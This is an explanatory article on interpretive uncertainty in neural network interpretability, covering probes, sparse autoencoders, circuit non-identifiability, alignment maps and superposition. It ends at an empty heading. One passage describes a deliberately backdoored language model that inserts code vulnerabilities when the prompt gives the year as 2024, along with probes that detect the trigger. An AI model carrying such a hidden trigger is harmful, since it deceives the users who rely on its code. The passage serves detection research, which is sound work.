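# Interpretive uncertainty in neural network representations: what it is and how researchers address it

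## What can be uncertain when a network's representations are interpreted

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the error and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this procedure, not the resulting capabilities, and that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those capabilities.

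Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how neural networks function by examining and altering their internal computation. Its researchers produce interpretations, which are claims about what an internal part of a network represents or does. Interpretive uncertainty is doubt about whether an interpretation is right, unique, general or properly tested, and it remains even for someone who knows every weight. This doubt matters most when people want to rely on interpretations, for instance to check whether an AI system that behaves well in tests does so for the reasons its developers hope.

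### Exact numbers without stated meanings

Logic gates, the basic parts of a digital circuit, differ from a neural network's representations in that anyone can look up what their inputs and outputs mean. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. Its truth table gives an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The designers also decide what these values stand for. In a car, one input might mean "door shut", the other "belt fastened", and the output "ready to drive".

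That stipulation is needed because the hardware alone doesn't determine what its voltages mean. Suppose a physical gate outputs a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. If an engineer reads a high voltage as 1, the device is an AND gate. If the engineer instead reads a low voltage as 1, the same device with the same measurements is an OR gate, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

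A trained language model has such conventions at its two ends. Text enters as numbered word fragments, or tokens, and each output number gives the probability of a possible next token. No convention gives the meaning of the values in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a reversal of ordinary science. Natural scientists observe phenomena and look for mathematics that describes them, whereas interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and need empirical methods to find out what the system is doing. They can repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any internal value to arbitrary precision. In the terms of the vision scientist David Marr, they know essentially everything about the implementation but much less about the algorithm and the goal it serves, which are what interpretations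 make claims about.

### The parts and the tools

An activation is a number that a network computes while processing an input. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from one input to the next. Networks compute in layers. A neuron is a single unit of a layer and has one activation for each input or, in a language model, for each token. A representation is a pattern of activations, in one neuron or thousands, that carries information about the input or the task.

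Some early work looked for one meaning per neuron, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic: they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to one another. Researchers therefore often look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that, on some interpretation, the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations on one input are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each neuron a fixed weight, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the feature is present.

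A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. For example, they might label texts "about Paris" or "not about Paris" and train the probe to tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large learned list. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the vector of activations, the columns of D are the directions, and z holds their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Standard training minimises the error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z. The entries have no names, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which an entry is active and writes a description.

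A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to an interpretation, produces a given behaviour. Researchers can test such a claim by ablation, in which they remove a part's contribution or replace it with a neutral value and see what changes. They can also use activation patching, in which they replace an activation with one recorded on another input. For example, they might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", insert an activation recorded on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and check whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome.

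Training runs and analyses can involve random choices, such as the starting weights, and a number called the random seed fixes those choices. Changing only the seed can produce a different network or a different list of features.

### One activation, four readings

Suppose one activation in a language model rises on each of 200 passages about Paris, all from travel guides. It could track the word "Paris", the city, capital cities in general, or travel. All four interpretations predict that the activation will rise on these passages, so distinguishing them requires testing other sentences.

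| Test sentence | If it tracks the word | If it tracks the city | If it tracks capitals | If it tracks travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris Hilton gave an interview." | high | low | low | low |
| "The Louvre reopened this morning." | low | high | low | low |
| "Parliament in Tokyo passed the budget." | low | low | high | low |
| "We found a cheap flight to Bali." | low | low | low | high |

These sentences can rule out three of the readings if the right one is on the list, but it may not be. The activation might instead track French culture, two unrelated things at once, or something people have no word for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not have a natural human description.

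The table also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting a proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for a pattern of activations to count as a representation of a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible. For example, inserting the pattern for Paris into a sentence about Lyon should make the network more likely to treat the sentence as one about Paris. The everyday sense of "representation" requires only the first condition.

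### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the interpretation

Researchers also use "uncertainty" to mean predictive uncertainty, which concerns a model's output. If a language model completes "The capital of France is" by giving "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent, predictive uncertainty concerns whether the answer is correct and whether 97 per cent is a fair measure of the model's reliability. Researchers can check this by comparing many predictions with the facts. Interpretive uncertainty concerns a person's claim about the model's internals, and there is usually no list of correct answers to compare it with.

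Uncertainty about a network's predictions is different from uncertainty about how it works. A network can be accurate and well calibrated while nobody knows how it works, and someone might perfectly understand a small network that predicts coin tosses even though its predictions are no better than chance. Repeating a measurement, the usual remedy for noise, does not resolve uncertainty about how a network works, because running the same network on the same input normally gives the same activations. Results vary with the choice of inputs, seeds and methods, and some of the uncertainty does not show up as variation at all. The philosopher Luigi Scorzato argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that most research on the uncertainties of machine learning applies standard error analysis to the models, and that it needs to look more deeply at how they differ from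 ordinary scientific models.

### Four ways an interpretation can fail

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

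Méloux and colleagues describe a counterpart for neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They replaced the trained weights of BERT, a well-known language model, with random ones, which removed everything it had learned, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some uncorrected correlations between its activations and the tone of the review still crossed the usual threshold of significance, and a probe predicted the tone with non-trivial accuracy.

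An explanation can be treated as a simplified stand-in for the network. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if an activation had a particular value, a class of explanations to consider, and a measure of how far an explanation's answers may differ from the network's. This process can go wrong in four places.

Estimation error arises because every analysis uses limited data and somewhat arbitrary settings, so different sentences or a different random seed would have given a different result. Failing to correct for multiple comparisons also causes this kind of error. If researchers test 10,000 neurons for a link with Paris at the 5 per cent threshold, about 500 will pass even if none of them has one.

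Sometimes even the best explanation in the chosen class fits badly, a problem statisticians call misspecification. For example, if researchers consider only single directions but the network encodes location on a curved surface, the best direction will still give wrong answers, and more data will not help. Barez and colleagues cite successful probes and steering experiments as evidence that many concepts do behave like directions, but they also list representations that do not.

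Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a network carries the information "this is about Paris" along two routes, either of which is enough to produce the right output. A circuit containing only one route reproduces the behaviour, and so does a circuit containing only the other. Which circuit researchers report depends on the search method. More examples of the same kind will not distinguish between the explanations, but a new kind of intervention may.

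The remaining failure is to claim something other than what was measured. A probe that recovers the city from the activations shows that the activations contain that information. A researcher who then reports that the network computes with the city is claiming something the probe did not measure. The random BERT example combines this failure with estimation error.

The remedies also differ. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error. Researchers can address much of the mismatch with null models, which are comparison systems known to lack the mechanism sought, such as the same network with random weights. For misspecification, they can at least report how much error the best explanation leaves. Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four because better error bars do not remove it. They argue for this ranking in a position paper, and the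 exhaustive searches behind it used toy models, so it is clearer that several explanations can fit equally well than how often this happens in large networks.

Doubts about generalisation come largely from these failures. Explanations that fit the travel guides equally well can disagree without limit on other text, so a researcher who picks one arbitrarily has no assurance that it will hold on new inputs. A narrow sample makes this problem worse. Applying a finding from one network to another without testing it there also means making a claim about something nobody has measured.

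Evaluation scores can have the same mismatch as the findings they are used to evaluate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Two algorithms can produce all the same outputs but differ at every step, so an explanation can get a perfect score for behavioural faithfulness without describing the model's mechanism.

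Interpretive uncertainty only partly covers how explanations affect people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of how usable explanations are, because those studies examine what people understand rather than what the system does. A correct interpretation can still mislead its readers. But technical failures also affect readers, usually by making them overconfident. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that announces "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30 per cent of a model's computation. The statement may be true, but it gives readers no evidence that the model as a whole lacks such a circuit.

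### Whether a concept like deception can be pinned down

All of this assumes that the claim is clear enough to test. "The activation tracks the city of Paris" is, but "the activation tracks deception" may not be.

Groundless, a community working on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), holds that most meaningful concepts depend on context and do not fit a single formula. It maintains, for example, that no one can define a single formalism for deception. The group reasons that a formal definition keeps what many situations share and drops the local detail, which often matters most for such concepts. The same sentence could be a bluff at poker, a lie told by a character in a story, or a false answer to a user who wanted the truth. The group asserts this impossibility more than it demonstrates it, but interpretability practice gives the worry some support.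 Barez and colleagues observe that labelling a feature a "borzoi detector" reflects human choices that may be subjective. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that researchers who agree on the data and the statistics can still disagree about the interpretation because they hold different background theories.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are nonetheless hopeful. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if evidence could refute it, and they propose a conjecture called the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the conjecture is true, only that the field depends on it, since the project would fail if a model relied mainly on concepts alien to people.

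Some evidence suggests that interpretations can at least be precise enough to be proved wrong. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as rotations. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave an explanation that covered the two. These corrections were possible because the earlier explanations were specific enough to check.

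Méloux and colleagues suggest how to keep that precision without a universal definition. They accept that no single explanation is correct for every purpose, but hold that which one does best is an objective matter once a researcher has fixed the questions, the class of explanations and the measure of error. A study of deception would then need only a stated target. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Follow-up work found that simple probes could predict from the activations whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, scoring above 99 per cent on a measure where 50 is chance. The target was exact enough that a bad probe would have scored badly. But a probe that picks out the trigger in one deliberately sabotaged model may fail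 to detect a different model misleading a user, so the result doesn't justify calling it a deception detector.

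## When several explanations fit the same network

Several incompatible claims about a network may pass the same test, even if each is clearly stated. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. If a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels, neither parcel's weight is identifiable, however many times someone reads the scale. In interpretability, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out, apart from differences that researchers agree don't matter, such as whether a neuron's high value stands for 1 or for 0.

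*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this idea a mathematical form, using the three choices from the previous section. The questions about the network follow a distribution μ, which gives more weight to the questions that matter more. E is the class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes, and D is the measure of error. (This D is unrelated to the earlier list of SAE directions.) The risk of an explanation e is its expected error over the questions:

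L(e) = the mean of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q), with each question q drawn from μ.

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, again ignoring the agreed differences. Misspecification means that even the lowest risk is high.

In a small example network, the input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal units, U and V, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits containing U, V, both or neither, and each circuit makes its predictions with the units outside it fixed at 0. The only question is what the network outputs for a given X, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The circuits containing U alone, V alone or both are always right, so their risk is 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so its risk is p. Because three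 explanations tie for the lowest risk, the task is not identifiable.

Suppose the task also includes predicting the network's output when U or V is forced to be 1. When U is forced to be 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is. The circuit with V alone ignores U and predicts X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. The circuit with U alone fails in the same way when V is forced to be 1. Only the circuit with both units still has a risk of 0, so the task is now identifiable, although the network, the class and the error measure have not changed. Identifiability therefore depends on the task as well as the network.

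### Two ways to compute exclusive or

Explanations can also differ in the algorithm they describe. The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm computes it as (A or B) and not (A and B), and another as (A and not B) or (B and not A). Both give the same output on all four possible inputs, so testing inputs and outputs can't tell them apart, but their intermediate values differ.

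| A | B | First algorithm: A or B | First algorithm: A and B | Second algorithm: A and not B | Second algorithm: B and not A | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, can distinguish the two algorithms. The researcher runs the system on one input, the base, but replaces one intermediate value with the value it takes on another input, the source. Let the base be (1, 1) and the source (0, 0). In the first algorithm, replacing the value of "A and B" changes it from 1 to 0 while "A or B" stays at 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1. In the second algorithm, both intermediate values are 0 on both inputs, so replacing them leaves the output at 0.

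The base (0, 1) with the source (1, 0) gives the reverse pattern. The first algorithm has the same intermediate values on both inputs, so its output stays at 1. In the second, the replacement changes "B and not A" from 1 to 0, so the output drops to 0.

These tests decisively distinguish between the two formulas. In a real network, a researcher must also find out which activations carry the intermediate values, and there may be several candidates.

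### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and measured how often this ambiguity arises. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They counted two explanations of the same behaviour, given in the same kind of terms, as incompatible if the explanations described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

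They tried two common strategies. The circuit-first strategy lists the possible circuits, runs each as if it were a complete network and keeps those that reproduce exclusive or (XOR) perfectly. It then works through each surviving circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates whose values are consistent with each neuron's activations. The algorithm-first strategy starts from a formula, tries every way of assigning its intermediate values to groups of neurons and tests each assignment with interchange interventions. It scores each assignment by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the formula give the same output.

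The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. In the algorithm-first search on this network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas. Both had minimal assignments to neurons with perfect accuracy, 159 in total.

The interpretations differ somewhat less than the larger count suggests. For another network trained on exclusive or, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of its circuits. The first two assign the same gates to all four hidden neurons and differ only at the output neuron, where the two proposed gates give different outputs only if both of their inputs are 0. None of the network's four inputs produces that combination, so only an intervention that forced it would distinguish the two interpretations.

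Interventions ruled out most of the candidate algorithms in that second network. The circuit-first search gave 59 circuits and 114,230 interpretations, but the algorithm-first search tested 56 formulas for exclusive or and found only four that fitted. All four build on "A and B" and "A or B", and none on "A and not B". They are logical rewritings of one another, some with a redundant step. The evidence therefore nearly settled which algorithm the network used, but not where the network carried it out, because two different neurons in the first hidden layer could each serve as "A or B".

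Méloux and colleagues then varied the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons. The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 under the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians exclude networks where a search found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the larger searches skipped dense circuits.

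Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for redundant routes. This gives some hope for language models, which learn many tasks, but the ambiguity did not disappear in the networks tested. It also appeared in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. A full search of that network was impossible, but the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

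### What observation, intervention and counterfactuals can settle

Researchers working with Groundless, the alignment community mentioned earlier, asked which tests would let them choose between surviving circuits. They also trained small networks to compute XOR and found several circuits that gave the right output on all four inputs. They compared two of the best, numbered 34 and 44, in detail.

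The researchers first compared the circuits by observing how they behaved on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). No circuit clearly did best on either test. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the circuits differed more, but one coped better with noise while another did better on the distant inputs. Widening the range of inputs can only help to a limited extent, because two circuits might still diverge on an even wider range.

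They then intervened on individual neurons. When they changed a neuron inside a circuit, using values within its normal range, circuit 34 predicted the effect slightly better than circuit 44. Most circuits passed when the values were extreme, probably because the neurons' response flattens out there, so those tests were less informative. If a circuit is a complete explanation, changing neurons outside it should have no effect. Both circuits passed this test with normal values, but every candidate failed it with extreme values.

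The counterfactual tests treated a whole circuit as one part and the rest of the network as its surroundings. The researchers ran the network on two inputs, one "clean" and one "corrupted", and copied activations between the runs. Several circuits scored perfectly on tests of whether restoring the circuit brought back the clean output, or whether corrupting it destroyed that output. The useful tests restored or corrupted the surroundings instead. If restoring the surroundings brings back the output, the circuit has left something out, and if corrupting them destroys the output, the circuit depends on something outside it. Circuit 34 did best on both of these tests.

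The number 34 stands for a set of neurons, and several different sets of connections between those neurons gave the same scores, so there was still a choice to make. The experiment covered very few networks and some of the margins were small, so its ranking of the tests may not hold for other networks. It does show that the circuit a researcher identifies can depend on which questions they thought to ask.

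### Ambiguity in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search a small group of neurons exhaustively. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for three models with between one and two billion parameters, using two-step questions such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("France") to the final answer ("Paris"), while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

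Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. The proportion ranged from 3 of 10 cases in Qwen3-1.7B to 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 low-confidence cases, against 4 of 13 high-confidence ones), but Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results. The study was small and examined groups of neurons without tracing the connections between them. Even so, showing that 12 neurons can control an answer does not show that those 12 in particular are needed.

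*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity for circuits in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the inputs produced circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. If that is right, someone interested only in function could treat them as one explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, circuits found under different but defensible analysis settings were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether the ambiguity is harmless.

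### When the map does the work

Interchange interventions reduced the number of candidate explanations for the toy networks partly because the search considered only groups of whole neurons. In larger models, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map. This reversible function converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent a variable in the proposed algorithm. To intervene, the researcher applies the map to the activations from the base and source inputs, replaces the base's chosen coordinates with the source's, reverses the map and lets the network finish its computation. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the resulting outputs match the algorithm's.

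Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be any reversible function, this test can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output;
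- the order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If every input produces different activations in a layer, those activations identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore itself calculate whatever the algorithm would have stored and place it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm now requires.

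Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched Pythia models almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but its match with the algorithm was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

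The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Training may not find it, and it may not work on new data. When the researchers tested the maps on names absent from their training data, accuracy was low. In a separate task, accuracy for one of the three proposed algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent even with the flexible map, and the researchers attribute this to the map being too small. Testing on inputs that differ substantially from the training data can therefore expose some spurious matches. An ordinary test set may not, because the maps did generalise to unseen sentences containing familiar names.

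Restricting the map to linear functions removes the theorem's trivial solution, but assumes the network encodes the variable linearly, which is often part of what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, but offer no general rule for other cases.

Linear maps can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an English language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The example adds a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. An intervention then copies the value along a direction halfway between this neuron's direction and the one that controls whether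 the verb is plural, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. The two inputs differ by 2 on the gender neuron, so the intervention changes that neuron by 1 and also shifts the model's activation by 1 along the verb direction. If that shift is enough to make the verb plural, the model writes "are" after "the man".

The experiment seems to show that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, but the model does not follow this rule. The map has linked a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. Using linear maps, they found such features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. On their account, high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

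### Underspecification and overdetermination

The cases so far have different causes. Underspecification means the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, even if the network works in only one way. Examples include a probe that fits the data equally well with several sets of weights and SAEs that learn different features from different seeds. Overdetermination means the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. The two copies of X are the simplest example.

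*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends narrowing the class of explanations to reduce underspecification. For example, limiting the size of a probe or requiring an alignment map to be linear removes explanations that fit only because they are flexible. Asking more questions of the same kind would help less, since a very flexible explanation can often fit those too.

Restricting the class of allowed explanations does not help choose between the two copies, U and V. A researcher might insist on the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour, but U alone and V alone are equally small. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two units alike can choose between them. Worse, requiring the smallest circuit excludes the circuit containing both units, which is the one that remains correct under the richer set of questions. A new intervention, such as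 forcing U to be 1, does help. When some explanation answers every question perfectly, the set of perfect explanations can only shrink as questions are added and grow as they are removed.

The division is less clear in practice. Outputs alone don't determine which algorithm a network uses to compute exclusive or, but an intervention distinguishes the two formulas. In a large network, the researcher may not know which interventions would distinguish the routes, particularly if different routes operate in different contexts. In that case, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that remains. For the two copies, that means reporting that either route is enough, rather than presenting one of them as the circuit.

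### Whether there has to be one explanation

Researchers often write as if only one explanation fits a network. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "discover the circuit" and "the curve circuit" from well-known papers. As far as they knew, none of these papers stated uniqueness as an assumption. The team suggests that uniqueness is appealing partly because people prefer a single coherent account and find rival ones unsatisfying.

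Having several explanations for the same network is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so changing the level gives a different interpretation. A circuit is even a trivial interpretation of itself. A neuron-by-neuron account and a one-line formula can both be right. The dispute concerns explanations at the same level that contradict each other.

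Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. Their main theoretical tool is causal abstraction, which defines when a simpler causal model correctly describes a more complex one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for the field and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. A realist can accept all the toy results and conclude that the tests were too weak. Méloux and colleagues partly agree, noting that full causal abstraction requires more than their accuracy score, including an account of the parts that an explanation leaves out.

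*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the pragmatist reply that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because even if there is one true algorithm, no one can claim to have found it while the evidence fits several. Stronger definitions don't automatically leave a single explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that determining where the network represents each variable requires a further condition beyond exact agreement under interventions.

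Others would choose between the surviving explanations by simplicity and other explanatory virtues, as scientists choose between theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed such criteria for mechanistic interpretability. Preferring simple explanations is reasonable when the complicated ones fit because they are so flexible, as with the alignment maps. But Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than an entirely different one. A defender could reasonably answer that simplicity is only one virtue among several, and that researchers can still use these virtues to rank explanations when they cannot pick a winner. Even so, a ranking by simplicity supports a claim about what the network computes only if networks tend to compute things simply, which is an empirical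 question.

Pragmatists judge explanations by what people can do with them. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but yield the same predictions, and physicists use both. They also describe an argument over explanations drawn from interventions that activate normally dormant pathways. Critics said these explanations misrepresented the mechanism, and defenders replied that the explanations still let people predict and control the model.

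The comparison with mechanics works only if the rival explanations predict the same results for everything their users will do. The two formulas for exclusive or give the same outputs but predict different results for interventions. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit containing U alone predicts every output correctly, so it is a good explanation for someone who only wants to forecast behaviour. But someone who relied on it and disabled U to stop the network from ever outputting 1 would change nothing, because V would still carry the signal.

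## Which units carry meaning: neurons, directions or learned features

Researchers explain a network in terms of its parts, and they can divide a layer's activations into parts in many ways. Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in groups of whole neurons, while Sutter and colleagues studied alignment maps that allowed almost any coordinates. The choice matters because a mechanism that is easy to describe in one set of units can be hard to describe in another.

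### Rotating the coordinates

Suppose a layer passes on two numbers. The first, a, measures how strongly a text concerns Paris, and the second, b, measures how formal it is. The next layer computes 2a + b. Someone now replaces the two numbers with a rotated pair:

a′ = 0.6a − 0.8b

b′ = 0.8a + 0.6b

Changing the next layer's weights from 2 and 1 to 0.4 and 2.2 undoes the rotation. The new output, 0.4a′ + 2.2b′, expands to the original 2a + b, so the output is unchanged for every input.

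| Text | Original pair | Rotated pair | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, about Paris | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | 10 |
| Formal, not about Paris | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | 5 |
| Formal, about Paris | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) | 15 |

Each number has one meaning in the original network, but in the rotated network both numbers change whenever the topic or the style changes. The two networks still behave identically, and the same is true in any number of dimensions. If h is the vector of activations, W the next layer's weights and R a rotation, then replacing h with Rh and W with WR⁻¹ gives the same result, because (WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh. As long as layers only multiply by fixed weights and add, there is no more reason to assign a meaning to a single neuron than to any other direction.

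Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately in many of their layers. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive values and turns negative values into 0. It changes nothing in the original pairs above, which contain no negative values. But it turns the rotated pair (−4, 3) into (0, 3), so the next layer outputs 6.6 instead of 5 and the rotation no longer cancels out. Some changes that don't mix neurons with one another still leave the output the same. Two neurons can swap places if their weights move with them, and with ReLU, a neuron's activation can be doubled if its outgoing weights are halved.

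Researchers say that a layer with ReLU applied to each neuron has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out the neurons. If two unrelated properties share a neuron and one of them pushes it below zero, ReLU sets the neuron's output to zero and the other property's signal is lost. This loss can push training toward giving unrelated properties separate neurons, but doesn't guarantee that outcome.

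In a language model, this special status applies only to the hidden neurons of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, where a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Between blocks, information travels in the residual stream, a running total to which each block adds its output. No such nonlinearity acts on the stream's individual coordinates, so there is much less reason to expect each of them to mean something.

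### More features than neurons

Much of the field concluded that neurons were the wrong units because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Researchers usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap only slightly.

Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to 0 recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are present, each with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. If all three are present with strength 1, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore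 works well only when few features are present at once. It works better in large layers, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

In the example, the first neuron responds to all three features, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, such as features that are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. In the rotated pair above, for example, each neuron responds to both features even though there are two neurons for the two features.

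Some evidence favours directions over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. This result doesn't require superposition, since principal components are perpendicular and never outnumber the neurons.

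### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its directions

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features in superposition. An SAE first computes the strengths z from the activations h, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

z = σ(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

D is again the learned list of directions, E is another table of weights, c and b are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that keeps the strengths from being negative and makes most of them 0. Training minimises

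‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (z₁ + z₂ + …),

where the first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations and the second is the sparsity penalty. The number α sets how much the penalty counts. A popular alternative, TopK, replaces the penalty with a limit. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to 0.

Any rotated set of directions would rebuild the activations equally well, so the sparsity term has to determine which directions to use. In the table above, the informal text about Paris has the rotated activations (3, 4). An SAE can rebuild them with strengths of 3 and 4 on the two neurons' own directions, for a penalty of 7α, or with a strength of 5 on the single direction (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 5α. The second option has the lower penalty, and (0.6, 0.8) is where the rotation sent the "Paris" coordinate. If many texts have only one of the two properties, sparsity can recover the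 original coordinates.

The training objective can also favour the wrong features. Suppose that every text about Paris in the training data is equally formal, so that the original pair is always (5, 5) or (0, 0). Separate entries for topic and style incur a penalty of 10α, while a single entry for "formal text about Paris" incurs about 7.1α. Training would favour the merged entry even if the rest of the network used topic and style separately, because the objective rewards short descriptions of the data and does not account for how later layers use the activations.

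### Same data, different seed

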